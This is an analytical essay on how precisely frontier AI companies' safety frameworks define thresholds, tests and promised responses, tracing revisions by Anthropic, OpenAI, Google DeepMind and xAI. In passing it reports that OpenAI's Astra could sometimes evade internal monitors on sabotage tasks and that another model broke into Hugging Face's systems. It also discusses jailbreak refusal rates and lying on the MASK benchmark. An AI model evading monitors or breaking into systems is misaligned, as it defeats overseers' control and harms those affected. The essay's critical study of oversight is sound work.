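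Only 4 of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through each procedure. After combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take around 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

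The paper also warns against treating the result as a worst case. Four in ten participants with access to AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Determined attackers might get more help from the models than these participants did.

In February 2026, Anthropic said the question was still unresolved and cited this "zone of ambiguity" as one reason for rewriting its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The laboratory results were ambiguous, and by the time they were ready, more powerful models had come out.

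Anthropic's wording also contributed to the ambiguity, because CBRN-3 doesn't quantify "significantly help". If the policy had defined significant help as tripling a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task, the trial would have been fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models fell short, since the upper end of the interval is 2.62. With a definition of 1.5 times, the same data would have been inconclusive. With a clearer threshold, the researchers would also have known how large an effect to look for, and therefore how many people to recruit.

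### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated AI research

In March 2025, Anthropic set a separate threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the model had not reached that level, and the February 2026 *Risk Report* gives the evidence.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 difficult software engineering problems | Solved 21.24 on average |
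| First internal research suite (improving machine-learning code and training small models) | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal research suite (scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research) | 0.613, above the rule-out line of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement across models | Fairly steady over about a year, with low confidence |

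The second suite had a clear rule that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer chose that figure by judgment, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it by slightly more than 0.01. The suite could therefore no longer rule out that equivalence, though the score doesn't show that the model could do a researcher's job. The first suite was also no longer much use for ruling it out. Anthropic conceded that the threshold was "not as straightforward to rule out" as it had been for earlier models.

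That left the staff survey as the strongest evidence that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic asked staff whether three months of improvements to the model's tools would give the model a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher. All the respondents said no, explaining that the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities.

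The question is specific, but the survey has limits. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample, their unanimous "no" would be compatible with about one in six staff believing the opposite. They all worked for Anthropic, and some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model. They agreed about the threshold, but their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic also did not say how many "yes" answers would have changed the verdict.

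METR (2026) reviewed the *Risk Report*'s section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had access to some non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion and raised significant issues with the rigor of the argument. The conclusion could still be true, so the review doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold.

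Two of Anthropic's decisions show how much depends on the rule for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed, even though the result of the planning trial was below the cut-off. It later decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed, despite a test result above the rule-out line. Both decisions are defensible on the full evidence, but nobody could have predicted them from the cut-offs.

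### Tests that expire

Opus 4.6 became too capable for one of its research suites to measure and passed the rule-out threshold on the other. Much the same had already happened in biology. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that, within a year, Claude had gone from trailing world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably outperforming them. Five months later, Opus 4.6 scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 22% for human experts. Anthropic now reports the result only to show the trend, because all the models it tests exceed the human score. Opus 4.6 also beat the human baseline on all four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic uses.

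Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. If a 2024 framework had ruled out danger for any model that scored below experts on a virology test, the rule would have stopped clearing new Claude models within about a year.

An expired test of this kind isn't dangerous in itself. If the company has to show that a model is below the threshold, every new model gets the stronger safeguards because the test can't clear it. Anthropic more or less adopted this approach after Opus 4. It applies ASL-3 safeguards to any model with similar or greater general ability, and reserves the expensive planning trials for weaker models that might not need them. But the company then learns less about its strongest models, including how close they are to the next threshold.

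A bigger worry is that a company whose models all fail an expired test has a commercial reason to prefer a replacement that they pass, and it may sincerely believe that the replacement is better.

More realistic tests don't solve the problem, because they take so long. Participants gained access to two new models during the laboratory trial, and the results were published six months after the final session. Small panels of experts are faster, but their opinions are harder to turn into a cut-off. In an outside review of a later Anthropic decision, MCNAIR found that most of the case for ruling out a higher chemical and biological threshold for Claude Mythos 5.1 rested on evaluations by people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

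### Fixing the procedure instead of the test

If named tests become outdated so quickly, a framework could instead specify how a company must choose them. The company might promise to select its tests and cut-offs before seeing any results, file them with an outside party, put at least a stated amount of effort into elicitation, and publish its reasons for every change.

The laboratory trial is a good example of how to change a cut-off honestly. After the sessions ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because of practical limits on the materials they had supplied. They disclosed the change and made it before learning which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have picked the new figure to favor either group. AI companies rarely give outsiders a way to check whether a cut-off was changed to favor a particular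 result.

Reed and colleagues propose a looser arrangement. Companies would publicly register results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected, but could still interpret the evidence differently when it arrived. Readers could then see when a company had changed its mind, and the company would presumably face some pressure to explain why.

Anthropic has moved toward specifying procedures, mainly for review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on how the company selects external reviewers of its Risk Reports, when they get access and what their reviews contain. When Anthropic introduced this system in February, it promised that reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest and nearly complete access. But the company appoints the reviewers itself, and it has to do so only in certain circumstances, which didn't apply to any of its models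 at the time. A review after the fact can expose a weak argument, as METR's did, but it can't stop a company from choosing a convenient test.

A company could follow an excellent procedure and still end up with a lenient test. Registering a cut-off of 0.6 in advance shows that nobody adjusted it to fit the result, but 0.6 may still be the wrong figure. Outsiders also can't predict the verdict as well from a procedure as from a named test. A framework that doesn't name its tests therefore needs to define more exactly what they should detect, including how much help counts as significant. That definition can stay the same while the benchmarks change. The company can list its current tests in a dated annex, so that readers can see which ones apply and when it replaces them.

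The procedure also has to cover what happens when a test becomes too easy for a model. One workable rule is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until it falls short on a harder test, which the company must name before running it. Under that rule, a survey of Anthropic's own staff would not have been enough after Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, and the company would have had to either find a harder test or apply the safeguards.

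## How specific must the promised response be?

A company could define its threshold exactly, run a demanding test and accept that its model has crossed it. If the company has promised only that it "may consider" further safeguards, it could still release the model without breaking that promise. Outsiders would know when the company had to make a decision but could not hold it to any particular response.

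### From "halt" to "may"

The table lists wordings from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and from other frameworks that Stelling and colleagues quote, roughly from firmest to loosest.

| Promise | Who makes it, and when | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| "halt further development" | OpenAI at Critical, until it has specified safeguards | Whether training stopped, if the company discloses it |
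| No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI at High | That some safeguards exist, but not that they are sufficient |
| "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Anthropic (version 2.2), if the required safeguards aren't ready | Roughly how long it took, but not what is acceptable |
| Stronger security is "recommended" | Google DeepMind, at some thresholds | Whether the company followed its own advice |
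| "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | xAI, if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | Nothing, because xAI keeps its word either way |

"Halt" is the easiest of these to check in principle, because a company either stops training a model or doesn't. But training happens in private, and outsiders usually learn of a pause from the company itself. A promise not to release a model is easier to police than a promise not to develop it, because anyone can see a release.

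At High, OpenAI firmly commits to withholding the model until the safeguards are sufficient, but the standard is loose because OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

### Naming the safeguard or the result

A company can make its response more specific by naming a safeguard, such as a type of encryption, or the result the safeguard must achieve. Stelling and colleagues scored the two separately, and also scored any evidence that the safeguards would achieve the result.

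| What the framework contains | Highest score | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| A target for security, in words | 90% | G42 |
| A target for misuse safeguards, in words | 75% | OpenAI |
| A target for misuse safeguards, in numbers | No higher than 10% | – |
| Security measures | 74% | Amazon |
| Misuse safeguards | 40% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Proof that security measures meet their target | 50% | Amazon |
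| Proof that misuse safeguards meet their target | 25% | Six companies |
| A commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |

Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security measures and names the encryption standards it uses. An auditor could confirm much of this by inspection, but that wouldn't show that a determined thief would fail. G42 instead specifies the result its security must achieve. One of its targets requires that it be "highly unlikely" that any malicious person or organization, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the model's weights. This is a stronger commitment than Amazon's, but it is harder to check because two auditors could inspect the same systems and disagree about what is highly unlikely.

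OpenAI scores lowest of the twelve (10%) for describing a security target in words, because it doesn't state how much security is enough. It does much better on misuse, where it requires its safeguards to establish that users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring catches those who do, or that the people with access can be trusted. But it says its list of possible safeguards "should not be construed as a definitive checklist".

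A numerical target for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that succeed, would need the same supporting detail as a capability test. OpenAI is closer to having such a target than its score suggests, because it commits to identifying a measure of effectiveness and "an efficacy threshold" for every safeguard. These thresholds may well exist, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them.

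Google DeepMind is one of only two companies to score above 0% for setting a quantitative security target. It earns 50% by tying its capability thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. RAND's five levels are based on the attackers a developer should be able to withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. These levels are grades rather than measurements, so they are only loosely quantitative. But they are useful because the company didn't write the definitions and can't quietly change them. An outside auditor can assess the company against a level, and readers can compare companies that cite the same one.

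But a framework can cite an outside standard without committing to meet it. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues praise for its reasoning, Google DeepMind warns that theft of a highly capable model could have lasting consequences for society, and concludes: "Substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended." This states how much security Google DeepMind thinks the model needs, but doesn't commit the company to providing it. Google DeepMind also lists safeguards against misuse only as measures that its response "may include".

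The four companies that share the top score for halting promise very different things. OpenAI commits to halting development at its Critical threshold but doesn't promise to withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models but has since removed that commitment. Meta would stop development, but only of a model that "uniquely" enables an attack. It is hard to see why xAI's "may temporarily" scores as high as the others, especially since the scoring method is supposed to penalize discretionary language.

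### What a framework requires and what it permits

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the wording of one framework more closely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies how an object makes actions easier or harder for particular people. In the theory's terms, a speed bump "requests" that drivers slow down, while a locked gate "refuses" to let them through. Only "demand" and "refuse" are fully binding, because nobody can work around them.

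They applied these categories to three groups of decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates), its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

| Category | What Coggins and colleagues place in it |
|---|---|
| Demands | Nothing |
| Requests | Tests for the main risks; safeguard recommendations from the advisory group; oversight by the board committee |
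| Encourages | Release of models with "Medium" capabilities, without additional safeguards |
| Allows | Decisions by the leadership to reject the group's recommendations or bypass it |
| Refuses | Any attempt by the group to block the leadership by delaying ("filibuster") |

The one outright refusal in the analysis therefore protects the chief executive's freedom to act. Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with a catalog of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it prioritizes testing for only three. They conclude that it guarantees no risk mitigation.

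That conclusion is partly built into the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which its owner can always ignore. By that standard no voluntary document could require anything, so the method can't distinguish OpenAI's "halt" from xAI's "may". Their tables also leave out the halt commitment, which is the firmest wording OpenAI uses. And because OpenAI dropped the Medium level from its framework, they infer that it encourages the release of Medium models, though dropping the level looks more like permission than encouragement.

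Their account of who decides is more convincing. OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and the board can reverse the decision "where necessary". The leadership can therefore decide against safeguards for a model that crosses the High threshold, even though the rule reads as automatic.

California's fines for breaking a framework could make some of these requests enforceable. But OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that law, and that document overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework* only in some areas. A regulator might therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

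### Promises that depend on competitors

Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it will do this only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim.

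Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50% (invented figures). The last condition would let OpenAI lower its own rate to 51%. The argument for allowing this is that people OpenAI blocks can use the other model, so strict safeguards burden legitimate users and protect few victims. Anthropic gave much the same reason in version 2.2 of its policy, arguing that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

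This argument works best if attackers can easily find and use the weakest model. If some attackers use whatever they already subscribe to, a second weak model does add risk. The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it allows every company to settle just above the worst one. OpenAI also doesn't commit to restoring its safeguards if the competitor improves.

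Such a clause means that the same test result can lead to different responses. OpenAI's framework otherwise requires a model that crosses the High threshold to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, but under the clause the required level depends on how well another developer's safeguards work. Outsiders can't determine that from the framework, and OpenAI itself may struggle to measure it. Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie standards to industry practice instead of an absolute level of risk.

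The conditions at least make any use of the clause public. But when the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI also has it consider, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and their known safeguards. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without invoking the clause, and it has not committed to announcing that.

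Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". That rule was cruder, but it didn't depend on what anyone else did.

### The first "Critical" model

In August and September 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time. When a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguard and security standards adequate for that level. It also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

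On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It also introduced stricter security and monitoring, and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. On August 18, it reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, but "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. Its largest planned training run was on hold, while smaller-scale training continued.

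OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. The pause looks most like the promised halt, but OpenAI says it came after a different event, in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, declared Astra Critical on September 1 and released it broadly on September 3. It did all three before publishing the update it had expected to make first.

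Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads a single sentence.

| What the wording leaves open | Reading that favors OpenAI | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| When must the halt begin? | When OpenAI concludes that the model is Critical (September 1) | When it can't rule this out (August 7) |
| What has to stop? | Work that doesn't meet the new requirements | All development of the model |
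| What allows work to resume? | Writing the new standards down | Putting them fully into practice |

The word "specified" favors OpenAI, because a company can specify a standard well before meeting it. On August 7 OpenAI listed the kinds of controls it was introducing, and by August 18 it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. If specifying the standards was enough, the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began, or never have been necessary. But if a model that might be Critical counts as Critical, and "halt further development" has its ordinary meaning, OpenAI should have stopped all of Astra's training until the standards were ready. None of OpenAI's announcements about Astra mentions the halt commitment, so outsiders can't tell which reading it adopted.

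OpenAI probably complied with the sentence as written, and it did slow down at considerable cost. But the sentence didn't specify how much it had to slow down, so a company under more commercial pressure could have done much less and cited the same wording.

The decision to release Astra raises a different problem, because the framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards met that standard. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

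That is a big improvement, about a fifth as many failures, but the announcement gives no target to compare it with. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, including automated classifiers and monitoring, so 59% isn't the chance of a successful attack. Without the efficacy thresholds OpenAI committed to setting, readers can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably enough, barely enough or so low that the other safeguards had to make up the difference.

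OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. It also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. If a Critical model is found to be able to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's framework requires the case for those safeguards to be "robust to the discovered capability". This requirement is fairly specific and applied directly to Astra, but the overview doesn't explain how OpenAI met it.

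The public also had little time to examine the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI wouldn't give a release date. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains the detailed assessment, is dated the same day.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, has since published its own evidence about Astra's capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute describes this as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April, which is consistent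 with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra. But the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result doesn't show whether those safeguards were sufficient for release.

A clearer halt commitment could be short. OpenAI could promise to stop all training of a model within two days of finding that it can't rule out Critical, and to resume only after publishing its new standards and having an outside reviewer confirm that they are in place. Outsiders could then have judged whether the smaller-scale training in August broke the rule. The commitment would need an exception for safety testing, because stopping all work on Astra on August 7 would have prevented the company from gathering the evidence that led to the model's rating on September 1. That exception could become a new loophole unless the commitment limited what counts as testing, for example by banning further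 updates to the model's weights.

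## What happened when companies made their thresholds less precise?

OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all removed numbers or named tests from thresholds before announcing that any model had crossed them.

### Anthropic's 2024 rewrite

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic tied one threshold to a test score. A model that passed half of a set of autonomy tasks would need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, out of concern that it might copy itself and keep running without human help. Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, removed this score and several other figures. The table draws on Anthropic's change log.

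| | Version 1 | Version 2 | What outsiders could still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Passing half the tasks triggers ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" triggers further testing and faster preparation | Whether Anthropic reports reaching the checkpoint |
| Choice of tests | Specified in advance | Anthropic must argue that the model is far enough below each threshold | Whether the argument is convincing |
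| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Enough to match likely attackers | Little, without an estimate of attackers' efforts |
| Safety margin | A sixfold increase in effective compute | An informal forecast | Whether Anthropic made a forecast |
| Time between full assessments | Three months | Six months' worth of accumulated improvements | The dates |

Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. Its old autonomy threshold was exact, but Anthropic had adopted it partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were, so it had never been very sure that the threshold marked a real danger. It also no longer believed that the abilities in question required ASL-3.

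SaferAI cut its rating of Anthropic's policy from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, objecting that the company had replaced measurable thresholds and specific safeguards with qualitative descriptions, which left outsiders with less to verify. Other critics complained that employees could now design tests as they went along, and that the final decision lay with a chief executive who had strong commercial reasons to release models. One reply was that version 1 had not fully specified any test either. Another was that the chief executive could only accept or reject a written case that a model was below the threshold.

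The first reply is partly right, because even Anthropic described the tasks in version 1 as placeholders. But a placeholder gives outsiders something to compare with what the company did. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
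- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- Its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic could identify most of these lapses because version 1 contained a date, a list or a number. The delay would have fallen within version 2's longer interval, and version 2 had no named tasks to replace or sixfold margin to miss. Poor elicitation would still have been a fault, but it would have been harder to prove.

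Anthropic concluded that it needed both more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. Flexibility is easiest to justify for the safety margin, which the company had no method of predicting with confidence, and hardest to justify for elicitation, where well-known techniques were missing and their absence could have made a model look less capable than it was.

Some parts of the policy became clearer. Anthropic specified when the testing interval began and ended and which attackers its ASL-3 security was meant to stop, and it introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards. A single overall rating can't show that a company has become both vaguer about its tests and clearer about its procedures. SaferAI's later study, which scored version 2.2, still placed Anthropic joint first on both of the study's main criteria for precise thresholds.

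### Weaker promises that stayed precise

Anthropic made two further changes in 2025 that reduced its obligations without making the wording vaguer. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Outsiders could have checked whether tests for ASL-4 existed when the first ASL-3 model appeared. Anthropic said that capability thresholds don't group neatly into levels, so the promise added needless complexity.

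In May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people that the company's security had to stop. It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. An auditor could apply either version about equally well, but the new one requires less. Anthropic said it made the change because the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk that ASL-3 was meant to address.

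A grader who looks only for vague words would miss both changes. A company can also add a number while loosening a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July it changed this to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. The new promise is easier to verify but, in a company with thousands of employees, much weaker.

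### Dropping the pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

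| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| At least one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

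The last row describes the situation that prompted the rewrite. It is not in Anthropic's table, but it follows from the other two rows. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Under version 2.2, an outsider who knew that a model had crossed a threshold and lacked the required safeguards could check whether Anthropic was still selling it. Under version 3.0, the outsider also needs to know what evidence Anthropic has about its competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information itself and will have to use its judgment.

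Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset but pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Both can be right, since a company can follow its written rules and still disappoint people who reasonably expected the main one to last.

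Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) added that the company might also pause in other circumstances. This clarified that Anthropic could do more than the policy requires, but did not restore the commitment.

The rewrite also changed which dangers have thresholds. Anthropic removed the thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons and for fully automating entry-level AI research, leaving only the higher AI research threshold for a dramatic acceleration. It added a threshold for models with the access and ability to sabotage important work, such as training their own successors. The reporting rules became more exact, with a Risk Report due every three to six months. When external review is required, Anthropic must ask the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

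Later revisions made at least one threshold clearer. In February, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that "significantly help" attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May, it has covered models that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and footnotes give examples of what the terms mean: the specialists number in the hundreds, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and the baseline is the best AI of 2023. The level of harm also changed, from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse. An evaluator now has much less to guess, although it is still hard to test whether a model can replace a specialist.

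### Four wordings of one threshold

Anthropic has revised its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research more often than any other.

| Version | What counts as crossing | What progress is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Two years' growth in effective compute within one year, estimated at about 1,000-fold | The average for 2018–2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could "compress two years" of AI progress into one | 2018–2024, with no figure |
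| 3.1 (April 2026) | A doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation, or models that could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, but further acceleration must also seem likely | That rate and the fastest sustained rate observed without such help |

The figure of 1,000 came from an estimate that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the formula and dropped the estimate. Readers then noticed another ambiguity, because "two years of progress" could refer to what AI models can do or to how productive researchers are. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the models' abilities.

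The same revision made the baseline harder to check. Outsiders can study progress between 2018 and 2024, but they can't observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed this year without AI. In July, Anthropic partly fixed this by adding a comparison with a rate it had observed over at least three generations of models.

That addition can also reverse the result. Suppose a company's models once improved by 15 points a year on some index without help from AI, and would now improve by only 6 points a year without it (invented figures). With AI's help, they improve by 14. That is more than double the expected 6, so the company meets the April requirement for the rate of progress. The July requirement is double the fastest observed rate, or 30 points a year, so the company doesn't meet it. Anthropic considered this kind of case and decided it should not count, since the trend might be continuing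 instead of accelerating. That is a reasonable argument about what the threshold is for, but the addition makes the threshold harder to cross.

Outsiders had little chance to see whether the change affected the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while the public version gave only "less than a factor of 2". The 0.03 difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the uncertainty in such a measurement. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

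METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AP (2026) summarized the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This differs slightly from the comparison in the policy, because AI may already have been speeding up the company's research a year ago. Cotra read the same assessment and wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thought the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version.

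Anthropic's documents from the following week look contradictory. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, gives the company's view that the model had not met the threshold, while the securities filing of November 10 declares the threshold met. The revisions help explain this. In February the threshold described what a single model could do, but since April it has also covered the pace of progress across models, including progress the company expects. A judgment about the newest model is therefore no longer enough to determine whether the company has crossed the threshold.

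### Google DeepMind's disappearing multiplier

Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI research less precise in two steps. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, gave the example of a model that made algorithms improve three times as fast. Version 2, from February 2025, referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. Version 3, from September 2025, mentions only acceleration from "historical rates".

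The figure in version 2 was not binding, because "e.g." made it an example. The company could have declared the threshold met at 1.5 times the old rate, or not yet met at 2.5 times. But the example showed roughly what "substantially" meant, and the fixed period gave outsiders a baseline they could calculate. If progress on some index averaged 10 points a year in 2020–2024, then rose to 15 in 2025 and 24 in 2026 (invented figures), the 2026 rate would be 2.4 times the 2020–2024 average but only 1.6 times the 2025 rate, and under version 3 either could be the right comparison.

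Google DeepMind announced that it had sharpened the definitions of its thresholds in version 3, but it did not explain why it had removed the multiplier. It may have had a good reason, since researchers disagree about how to measure AI progress and a figure of 2 might have suggested more agreement than exists. It could also have wanted more discretion. Outsiders cannot tell from the revision which explanation is right.

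In version 3 of its framework, Google DeepMind did add a threshold for harmful manipulation and widen its safety reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds. But the Future of Life Institute was still asking the company for measurable thresholds in July 2026.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a finished one in August. The draft named thresholds that are missing from the August text, which does, however, contain two numerical criteria for releasing a model. One is the 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. The other is that the model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when put under pressure.

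Both criteria are easy to apply once xAI discloses the results, but neither tracks the danger very well. The 1-in-20 rule depends heavily on which questions are in the test. A model that answers 10 of 100 restricted questions fails. If 110 crude questions that it always refuses are added to the test, the same model passes with 10 out of 210, or 4.8%. The rule also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A weak model that answers 6% of the questions fails, while a far more capable one that answers 4% passes, even though its few answers might help an attacker much more.

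xAI uses the MASK criterion to measure loss of control, and a limit of one half is very lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still qualify for release. Even a much lower rate would be limited evidence that the model is under control, because a model that makes honest statements in a test might still act against its users' wishes when it has tools and a long task to complete.

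The 1-in-20 rule is the only evidence against SaferAI's conclusion that no company sets a measurable standard for misuse safeguards. MASK doesn't count against it because it measures the model's honesty, not how well a safeguard works. xAI applies the same refusal limit to every model, so the standard doesn't become stricter as models become more dangerous.

### What a change log can show

Of the three companies, Anthropic has left by far the best record of its changes, so its retreats are the easiest to find. A grader should be careful not to penalize it for keeping better records. Still, the record is least detailed for the largest changes. In May 2026, Anthropic linked to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the major rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. The change log's entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post for the reasons.

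On its website, Anthropic called the April revision of the AI research threshold minor and wrote that it did not significantly change the policy's substance. But in the policy's change log, the company acknowledged "some substantive changes" in how it applies the threshold.

The dates in the log are useful in themselves.

| What Anthropic changed | What else was happening |
|---|---|
| Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level (March 2025) | It released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards two months later |
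| Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security (May 2025) | It activated ASL-3 the same month |
| Removed the entry-level research threshold (February 24, 2026) | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out this threshold for new models was becoming increasingly difficult |
| Added a second comparison to the acceleration threshold (July 8, 2026) | METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed by July 15 |

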